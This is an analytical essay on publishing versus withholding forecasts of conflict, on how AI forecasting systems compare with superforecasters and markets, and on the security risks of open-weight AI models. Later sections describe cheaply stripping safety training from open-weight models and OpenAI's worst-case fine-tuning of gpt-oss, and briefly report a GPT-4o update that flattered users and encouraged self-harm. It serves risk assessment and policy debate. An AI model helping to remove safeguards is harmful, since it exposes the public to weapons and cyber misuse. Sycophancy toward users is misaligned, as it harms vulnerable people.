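The European Union publishes the method behind its Global Conflict Risk Index but not its list of priority countries. The index estimates the probability and intensity of conflict in 140 countries over the next four years and multiplies the two to get a risk score, according to *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Officials then add the judgements of country experts, and the results can lead to mediation or economic aid, says EUISS, the EU's security research institute.

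### The reasons governments give for secrecy

A published forecast can expose the source behind it. Suppose a general is planning an attack and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign agency has a spy on his staff. The agency would publish a high forecast of an attack 90 per cent of the time if it had a spy, and 5 per cent of the time, based on public news, if it didn't. If a high forecast appears, the general should raise his estimate of the chance of a spy to 67 per cent. He might then change his plans or search his staff. The argument doesn't apply to VIEWS, which uses only public information. A government could also avoid the problem by forecasting from public data alone, but its forecast would then leave out what the spy had learned.

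Publication can also offend the government it describes. If an embassy publishes a 20 per cent risk of war in country A, ministers there may stop talking to it, and investors may leave the country. Universities can be blunter because they have no embassy to protect. PRIO's experience suggests that much of the sensitivity concerns how governments use forecasts, since they are happy to use public ones as long as nobody knows what they do with them. A foreign ministry can therefore let academics publish the risk and keep its own plans private.

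A third worry is that warnings will help the people causing the danger. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, reviewed eleven systems for the British government and recommended a "closed" one, because malicious actors might act on the warnings. A militia that sees peacekeepers' attention shifting to one district could attack another. Sweijs and Teer list this as a risk but don't estimate how often it happens. The militia already knows its own plans, so it seems unlikely to learn much from a coarse monthly map, though it could learn more from a daily roster of peacekeepers' patrols.

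The British government has acted on both views. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office took over the unit behind Sweijs and Teer's report. It also paid for the project in which Mueller and colleagues developed their local forecasts, which are free to download.

Outsiders can't catch mistakes in a closed forecasting system, so its operators have to. Sweijs and Teer advise operators to compare several models and data sources and to consult trusted advisers who know local conditions. This helps if the advisers are willing to disagree with the government. It won't help a government that doesn't want to hear warnings, and such a government can also leave a secret forecast unread.

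### When a public warning system stopped

The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan. It publishes hunger forecasts, and its analysts consider conflict as one of the causes. Mapping Africa Transformations, a site about African development, calls it the most widely used such model in West Africa. When the US government froze foreign aid at the end of January 2025, FEWS NET had to stop work, and its website went offline until the middle of the year.

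Agencies that had planned around FEWS NET's forecasts lost them without warning. Some could turn to other sources, including a UN-backed system for classifying hunger, but FEWS NET had been one of that system's main contributors. This is evidence that people relied on a public forecast, though it is hard to tell how many went hungry because the forecasts stopped, since aid stopped at the same time.

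The interruption also shows a limit to openness. Anyone who had saved the old reports could still read them, but new ones required paid analysts with local contacts. Even the VIEWS team, which publishes its code, told its funder that its database had become extremely hard to maintain, partly because staff had left. An outsider who copied the code would face the same problem.

In December 2024, a month before the freeze, FEWS NET embarrassed its sponsor, the US government, by publicly warning of famine in northern Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly attacked the report, saying it overstated how many people still lived there, and FEWS NET withdrew it after the US government asked for a review. The size of the remaining population was a factual question, and because the report was public, aid groups and journalists could examine the evidence for themselves, although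 a supporter of secrecy could say the dispute would have been better held in private.

### When a government published its own secret forecast

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American officials disclosed what their intelligence agencies expected. In early December 2021 they told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in the new year, and released satellite photographs as evidence. In January Britain named a politician it said Moscow was considering as Ukraine's leader. In early February the Americans said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

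Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials published their conclusions but kept their sources secret, which protected the sources but made the forecast hard to check. French and German officials saw the same troops but doubted that Putin would use them, and many people remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that the Americans had been right and that his own analysts had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia. Public forecasting systems could not settle the question. Conflictforecast.org, for example, excludes invasions, and if a model was trained mostly on civil wars, its training data would have included few cases like this.

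The disclosures didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, but their defenders argue that they spoiled Russia's planned pretext and helped allies agree on sanctions within days. Both effects are plausible, though nobody knows what Russia or the allies would have done without the disclosures. The agencies that correctly predicted the attack also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, which it didn't.

Ukraine bore much of the cost of the public warnings of a Russian invasion. In late January 2022 President Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic, because money was leaving the country. He later told the *Washington Post* that warning Ukrainians from October onwards, as the Americans wanted, would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Some Ukrainians blamed him for not warning them, since people in towns near the border might have left in time. The forecast was as useful to those residents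 as to any government, but their president had economic reasons to play it down.

If Putin had called off the attack because the Americans had exposed it, the sceptics in Paris and Berlin would probably have called the warning a false alarm.

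## AI forecasters, and who profits from keeping them private

A government that wants a forecast of an unusual event can hire a team of superforecasters, who may charge more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. The start-up FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that take ten minutes and cost a few dollars. If these are about as good, people who could never afford superforecasters can now buy comparable forecasts. But companies can sometimes earn more by keeping their best forecasts private.

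### What goes into an AI forecaster

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research process. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) tested FutureSearch's system on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

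*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a system that the hedge fund Bridgewater built. Several copies of a language model research the same question separately, and each chooses its next search based on what it has found. Their answers vary a lot, because one copy may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging the answers works well, and better than asking another model to weigh them and choose a final figure, because that model gives too much weight to outliers. Bridgewater's system instead uses a supervisor model to find where the copies disagree and run further searches to settle those points.

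The last step moves the result further from 50 per cent, as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers' forecasts, because language models tend to hedge and may give 60 per cent when 85 would be right.

Search greatly improved the language model's forecasts. On questions taken from prediction markets, its Brier score was 0.116 when it could neither search nor see the market price, and 0.085 when it could search freely. The kind of search also mattered. On the wider ForecastBench set, one provider's results barely helped when the model had to choose its queries in advance.

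Some companies add data that rivals lack. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system datasets that sit behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their records to decide whom to trust. Builders can also rerun a system on past events after each change. This is difficult because a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reveals the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 per cent of their search results leaked information from after the forecast date.

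### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on two sets of these questions and on 322 busy prediction markets, each at five dates. The table gives the Brier scores.

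| Questions | Bridgewater's system | Superforecasters (median) | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498) | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| ForecastBench, updated set (602) | 0.110 | 0.115 | – |
| Market questions from the original set (76) | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Busy markets (1,610) | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |

The differences between the system and the superforecasters are not statistically significant. The system had the market price on the 76 market questions, and on the busy markets it did worse than the price. Bridgewater ran the test after all of these events had happened, so leaked answers could have helped the system a little.

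The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) evaluated forecasts made before the events happened. Cassi's system led the table, and it and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For the other two companies, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

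The superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared systems that improve every month with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teams of forecasters usually beat individuals. It also says that some of the "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really tests of looking up data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

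A test run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoids most of these objections. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on new questions. The professionals have three days and can talk to each other, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points a question, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did. In spring 2026, on 99 questions, they led by 1.25 points, or about 1 per cent more probability.

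The newest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Professional forecasters were ahead of the bots by 0.26 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. But when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

The Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, got more press coverage. On 5 September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus forecasters had earlier given a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning. The human entrants may not have been the world's best, and a season has only about fifty questions. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

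Questions in these contests mostly resolve within months. A later post on Astral Codex Ten lists areas where AI forecasters are less proven, including forecasts decades ahead and conditional forecasts, on which systems did significantly worse in a test about a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

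### Whether the scores come from copying the market

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an entrant can score well by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 entries with the prices entrants had been shown. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple comparisons.

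The institute also runs its own simple models with and without the price. On its index, always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' score above 50 therefore came from the price, and their own contribution lowered the score slightly.

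Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against the market's 0.100. They had also seen the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus tested these two separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and in those tests both seem to have added something to the price. An entrant whose forecast matches the price may also have reached it independently.

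An AI forecaster that copies market prices is less useful where no market exists. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. There is little trading on whether a district of country A will see fighting in March, so a forecaster that relies on prices would be of little help to a ministry trying to predict it.

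On the busy markets, Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have included information or analysis that the price did not reflect. A trader can profit from such a forecaster even though the market is more accurate on average.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots that had the same prompt and differed mainly in the language model they used. GPT-5.1, a closed model, came first with an average of 11.3 points. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek 3.2, came fifth with 7.2, and the margins of error overlap. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer made a bigger difference than the gap between the two models, since it scored only 4.6 on the standard setting.

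Several groups have trained open-weight models to forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenForecaster 8B, a small model trained on questions generated automatically from news stories and rewarded for accurate, well-calibrated answers. The team reported that it matched much larger closed models on events from May to August 2025, and released the weights, code and data. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions that had already resolved. The model's score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both results come from the builders' own tests on past events, and neither shows that an open-weight model could win a live tournament.

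The scaffold, meaning the procedure around the model, now seems to matter more than it did. Metaculus's best simple bot came second of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Part of that drop is because most of the leading builders were using newer models. Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, and Astral Codex Ten's later post put general models about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

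A lead of a few months is hard to keep. Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists. Jeffrey Liang won the September Cup after spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Paid data may be easier to protect, though Metaculus found no clear winner when it tested one model with different search services.

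Openness can also be partial. The highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, nostreambot, came 11th. Anyone can copy its code, but the code sends questions to leading companies' hosted models, so users would have to find a substitute if those companies cut them off.

### Why a forecast loses value when others have it

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models traders who can either buy information about an asset's future value or infer what they can from its price for free. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain none, and paying would be worthwhile again. The market can reach equilibrium only if the price reveals just part of what the informed traders know. The price doesn't reveal everything because some people trade for unrelated reasons, and other traders can't tell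 their orders from the informed ones.

In the model, traders stop buying information when the variance left to someone who sees only the price, divided by the variance left to someone who has the information, equals e^(2ac). Here c is the cost of the information and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a times c is 0.1, someone who sees only the price faces 22 per cent more variance than someone who has the information. Cheaper forecasts make prices more informative, which benefits everyone who reads prices.

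Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if war breaks out in country A next month. An informed fund puts the chance of war at 20 per cent. For every 10,000 contracts that informed funds buy, the price they all pay rises by 1 cent. Each fund buys the amount that maximises its expected profit, given what the others buy.

| Who has the forecast | Price of the contract | Expected profit for each fund |
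|---|---|---|
| One fund | 12.5 cents | $5,625 |
| Two funds | 15 cents | $2,500 |
| Three funds | 16.25 cents | $1,406 |
| Nine funds | 18.5 cents | $225 |
| Everyone | 20 cents | $0 |

If the forecast costs $2,000 to make, two funds will make it and a third will not. If an institute publishes it before anyone trades, nobody makes money from it, and someone else has to pay the $2,000. VIEWS can publish because funders pay for it. A company selling to traders would do best with one customer, who could pay up to $5,625 for the forecast. Nine customers would make only $2,025 between them. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers.

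Bridgewater's paper describes its procedure in detail but does not name its search providers or release its news archive or daily forecasts. Publishing a method can attract staff and clients without reducing the value of the unpublished forecasts.

The owner has less reason to keep a forecast secret after trading on it. A fund that bought at 12.5 cents would want everyone to know about the 20 per cent forecast, because it could then sell at a profit without waiting to see whether war broke out. A dishonest fund would announce 40 per cent, and donors, investors and a neighbouring country's army might react to the false figure. A forecast from someone with a position in the market therefore deserves more suspicion than one from a university.

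Most questions have no market to trade in, so a forecast about them is worth only what a customer will pay for it. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. Such customers often want forecasts for their own planning and lose little if others have them too.

### What the trading records are worth as evidence

Profits would be good evidence of skill, since a trader who only copies the market price can't make any. The most striking claim is that one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch said its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew 6 per cent between June and September 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, a founder also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

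Luck alone could produce such a record if enough people tried. In a series of fair bets, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most 1 in 55,000, whatever the strategy. If a million people each started with $35 and kept betting until they reached that sum or lost everything, we would expect up to 18 to succeed. The founder's return drew attention because it was extreme, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, while the many people who lost their $35 went unreported, which is an example of survivorship bias.

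Some independent evidence supports Preseen. Its AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, although one of its bots was in 40th place partway through the summer cup. A 6 per cent gain over three months could come from a few good bets. Secrecy distorts the evidence as well as survivorship bias, because a fund with an excellent private forecaster has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

The founder told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy money available on Kalshi. Grossman and Stiglitz would predict this, since his trades moved prices closer to the truth and left later traders less to correct.

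### How trading gives a secret away

In the example of country A, a single fund's purchases raise the price from 5 to 12.5 cents, halfway to its secret forecast. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) finds that the price also moves halfway, on average, in a model where one insider trades once among people who buy and sell at random. The insider limits the size of the trade to avoid moving the price too far. Anyone can look up the new price without knowing who caused it, so the forecasts of an AI that relies on prices will include part of the insider's knowledge.

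This matters most when the secret is a military operation. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly beforehand, an anonymous account on Polymarket, another prediction market, had bet roughly $33,000 on his removal, and it made about $400,000. In April, American prosecutors charged a soldier who had taken part in the operation with placing the bets. Israeli prosecutors had charged a reservist and a civilian in February with using classified information to bet on military operations on the same site. These charges are not proof of guilt, and investigators may have missed other cases.

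The Maduro bets paid out about 13 times the stake, so the account must have bought at an average of 7 or 8 cents. The price therefore still implied a chance of well under 10 per cent that Maduro would be removed, while somebody who allegedly knew about the raid was buying. A Venezuelan officer who watched only the price would have learned little. But Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, and he would have learned more from seeing a new account make large, one-sided bets on an unlikely outcome. He would also have seen false alarms, since people without inside information make such bets too.

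In these cases the suspects were on the attacking side and the danger was to their own colleagues, whereas critics of the Pentagon's cancelled market had worried about terrorists. An insider who has bet on the date of an operation also has a reason to want it to go ahead on that date.

Markets could forbid officials to trade, and prosecutions may deter some of them. But these markets are accurate partly because some traders know more than others, and banning contracts about war would also remove a public forecast of it. The public would lose little from such a ban when traders have only public news, because a good AI forecaster can read the same news.

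### Hostile states or a privileged few

Wide access to AI forecasts worries some of the people who sell them. Veselovsky said that good could come of the technology but that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. A government planning an attack could ask a forecaster how its neighbours would respond, and revise the plan until the risk of intervention looked low. Withholding commercial systems would probably not prevent this. If one hobbyist with a few thousand dollars can win the Metaculus Cup, an intelligence service can build something comparable. It would not need American models, since DeepSeek's were not far behind.

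The opposite worry is that only funds and governments will have the best forecasts. Veselovsky also thinks that AI systems will soon dominate sites like Kalshi, leaving ordinary traders without expensive tools little chance of a profit. These traders would lose money to better-informed opponents, but anyone could get better forecasts by reading the prices. On questions without a busy market, people could not learn from prices what forecasts paying clients had bought. A mining company, for example, could know the risk of war in a province before the people who live there.

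So far the evidence is against extreme concentration. Ordinary users can buy a forecast for a few dollars, and hobbyists compete with well-funded start-ups. That could change if paid data turned out to be the main advantage, or if companies reserved their best models for chosen customers.

Hosted access also reveals the customer's interests to the company. A foreign ministry that asks ten times in a week about a coup in country A shows that it is interested in one, whatever answer it gets. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, with a search archive it had already downloaded. The forecasts might be a little worse, and an adversary could also run the model privately.

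## Security effects of publishing model weights

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep their use private from the developer. This privacy protects a foreign ministry that doesn't want an AI company to know it is worried about a coup, but it also protects adversaries. That is one reason many people think developers should not publish the weights of highly capable models. Their full argument has five premises: the model adds a dangerous capability, users can remove its safeguards, removing them costs little money, nobody can monitor what people do with their copies, and the developer can never recall the weights. They worry mostly about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

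### Whether open-weight models add dangerous capabilities

Leading AI models do well on tests of knowledge that could be dangerous. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, they now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and solving problems in the lab. In 2025 they also began to complete cybersecurity tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years' experience.

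Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that the open-weight models her team tested were "quite comparable" to frontier ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released a few months earlier. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained well behind the leading American models.

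A model that scores high on a biology test does not by itself give an attacker a weapon. Guerra points out that the attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, and release it, and that it is hard to test how much a model helps with the whole process. In a 2025 laboratory study by the research organisation Active Site, language models did not clearly help novices do lab work.

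How reassuring that result is depends on why the novices failed. If lab work mainly requires hands-on practice, a better model would not help much. But SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and RAND read the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help novices.

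Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so knowledge is probably easier to turn into harm than it is for attacks that do. Defenders can use the same models, but Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must protect against all of them. In an early poll he cites, experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse rather than either threat, and this harm did not require a leading language model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images.

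### How easily users can remove safeguards

Anyone who runs a model's weights can leave out its filters. Undoing its safety training takes more work, but Guerra's team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost". Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. People who can't do this themselves can often download a copy that somebody else has altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss appeared after its release.

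Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without being modified. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

Gomes replies that closing a model does not solve the problem. The 20-cent experiment also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through its API. He concludes that a policy aimed only at weights misses the real weakness. This is a good objection to the claim that closed models are safe, but it is weaker against the claim that they are safer than open ones, because a company that hosts a model can inspect customers' fine-tuning data or stop offering fine-tuning.

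Researchers have tried to train models to be tamper-resistant, meaning that their safeguards are harder to remove. They measure this resistance by how much further training a safeguard survives. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal harder. Gomes cites a 2025 AISI finding that safeguards could still be removed in minutes. Guerra said in 2026 that it was unclear whether researchers would ever make safeguards that resist tampering.

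Making safeguards expensive to remove also helps less than it seems. Suppose tamper-resistant training raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $1 to $50,000, and a thousand opportunistic misusers want an unrestricted copy. None of them would pay $50,000, but if one skilled group pays and posts the result, they can all get it for free.

### Whether anyone can monitor misuse or recall a model

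In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If the same people had used a downloaded model, probably nobody else would have seen their requests.

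Banned users can switch to an open-weight model, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places with less oversight. He cites the smuggling of AI chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefits of restricting access. Smugglers and office workers also differ from people planning an attack, some of whom may not be careful enough to switch models.

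Casper and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI fixed the problem for everyone by restoring the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing one model can make others less secure.

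Withheld weights can also be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Thieves would get a stronger model than most published ones, perhaps with no safeguards. But a government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so far fewer people would get the model than if it were published.

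### Marginal risk and how small increases add up

Even if all five premises are true, publishing a model might do little harm, because people who would misuse it may already have something as good. Kapoor and colleagues made this point in 2024, and Zhang takes his definition of marginal risk from them.

Suppose criminals break into 40 hospital computer systems a year using existing tools, and would break into 44 if a developer published the weights of a new model. They might use the new model in all 44 attacks, but the release would have caused only 4. If hospitals could use the same model to find their own weaknesses and prevent 6 of the 44 attacks, the release would lower the total from 40 to 38.

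The estimated number of extra attacks depends on what the new model is compared with. If it is compared with last year's models, the 4 extra attacks might become 10. If a rival is about to publish an equally good model, the release only brings the 4 extra attacks forward by a few weeks. Zhang notes that assessors often find it hard to agree on a baseline.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If there are 40 successful attacks a year and each new release raises that number by a tenth, the first release adds only 4, but after ten releases there are 104 attacks a year. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that its own release had made things only slightly worse. Two developers with equally good models could each argue that their release adds nothing, because the other will publish anyway.

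A limit on total risk would avoid this, but it would be awkward to apply. If the limit were 100 attacks a year, the tenth developer would have to withhold a model that adds 9 attacks, while the nine earlier models, which together added 54, would stay in circulation.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, one of its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out, before release, the worst that somebody could do with the model. The company trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and to stop refusing harmful requests. It assumed an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

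They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | About the same |
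| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 80% | Worse | About the same | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | – | Slightly worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | – | Both failed every time | Not tested |

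In the second row, Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes a slightly later version, reports a higher score for o3. SecureBio ran four further biology tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model's biological capability is "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The company had already judged that o3 did not reach this level, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not either, even after the extra training. The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker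 could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but so many would be conspicuous on a live system. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small marginal risk, and OpenAI went ahead.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a changing baseline, by its own internal standards and without external oversight. The model card supports the first objection. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and the model card cites them as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, the same model would probably have looked like a bigger advance.

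The complaint about oversight is partly right. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. But it asked METR only for suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, not for an opinion on whether to publish the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to let OpenAI approve its account. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came.

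Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they understated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine their conclusion about marginal risk. They also acknowledge using fairly small training sets and simple tools, which might undermine that conclusion, since a determined adversary might get more out of the model. METR adds that the study left out better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model for its own research and then published the result.

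They also warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to the High level without any single large step. That may already have happened. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. But overall capability is only a rough guide to biological capability, and CAISI's comparison doesn't settle whether open-weight models have reached the High level.

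Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who says that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, a rule requiring developers to prove safety before publishing would block every release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for the opposite burden of proof, with governments restricting open models only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. But such evidence might arrive only after an attack, when nobody could withdraw the weights. Much of the disagreement about release is over whether it is worse to block a safe model or to publish a dangerous one.

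### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer might be able to safely publish a model that never learned anything dangerous. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and Casper and colleagues say this knowledge is hard to remove later. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving harmful material out of the training data can protect a model against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defences afterwards. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering the data took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

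How well this works depends on what the developer leaves out of the training data. Casper and colleagues find that it can work for entire fields of science, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. Whether it can work for hacking is also unclear, because people need much of the same knowledge to defend computers.

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not halved. Halving a dataset does not reliably remove the facts in it. If ten documents contain a fact and the developer independently discards each with a probability of one half, the chance that the fact disappears from the training data is about one in a thousand.

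Biological sequence models may suit this approach better. They learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and can predict how a genome continues much as a language model predicts the next word. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to help write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen designs produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Sequence models can also be fairly small, so rules that apply only to the most expensive AI models might not cover them.

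Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data before publishing its weights in 2025, and the model was poor at predicting those viruses' genomes. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria, which might one day help doctors treat infections. Separating the two groups was fairly easy because databases record which species a virus infects, but documents about laboratory technique have no comparable label.

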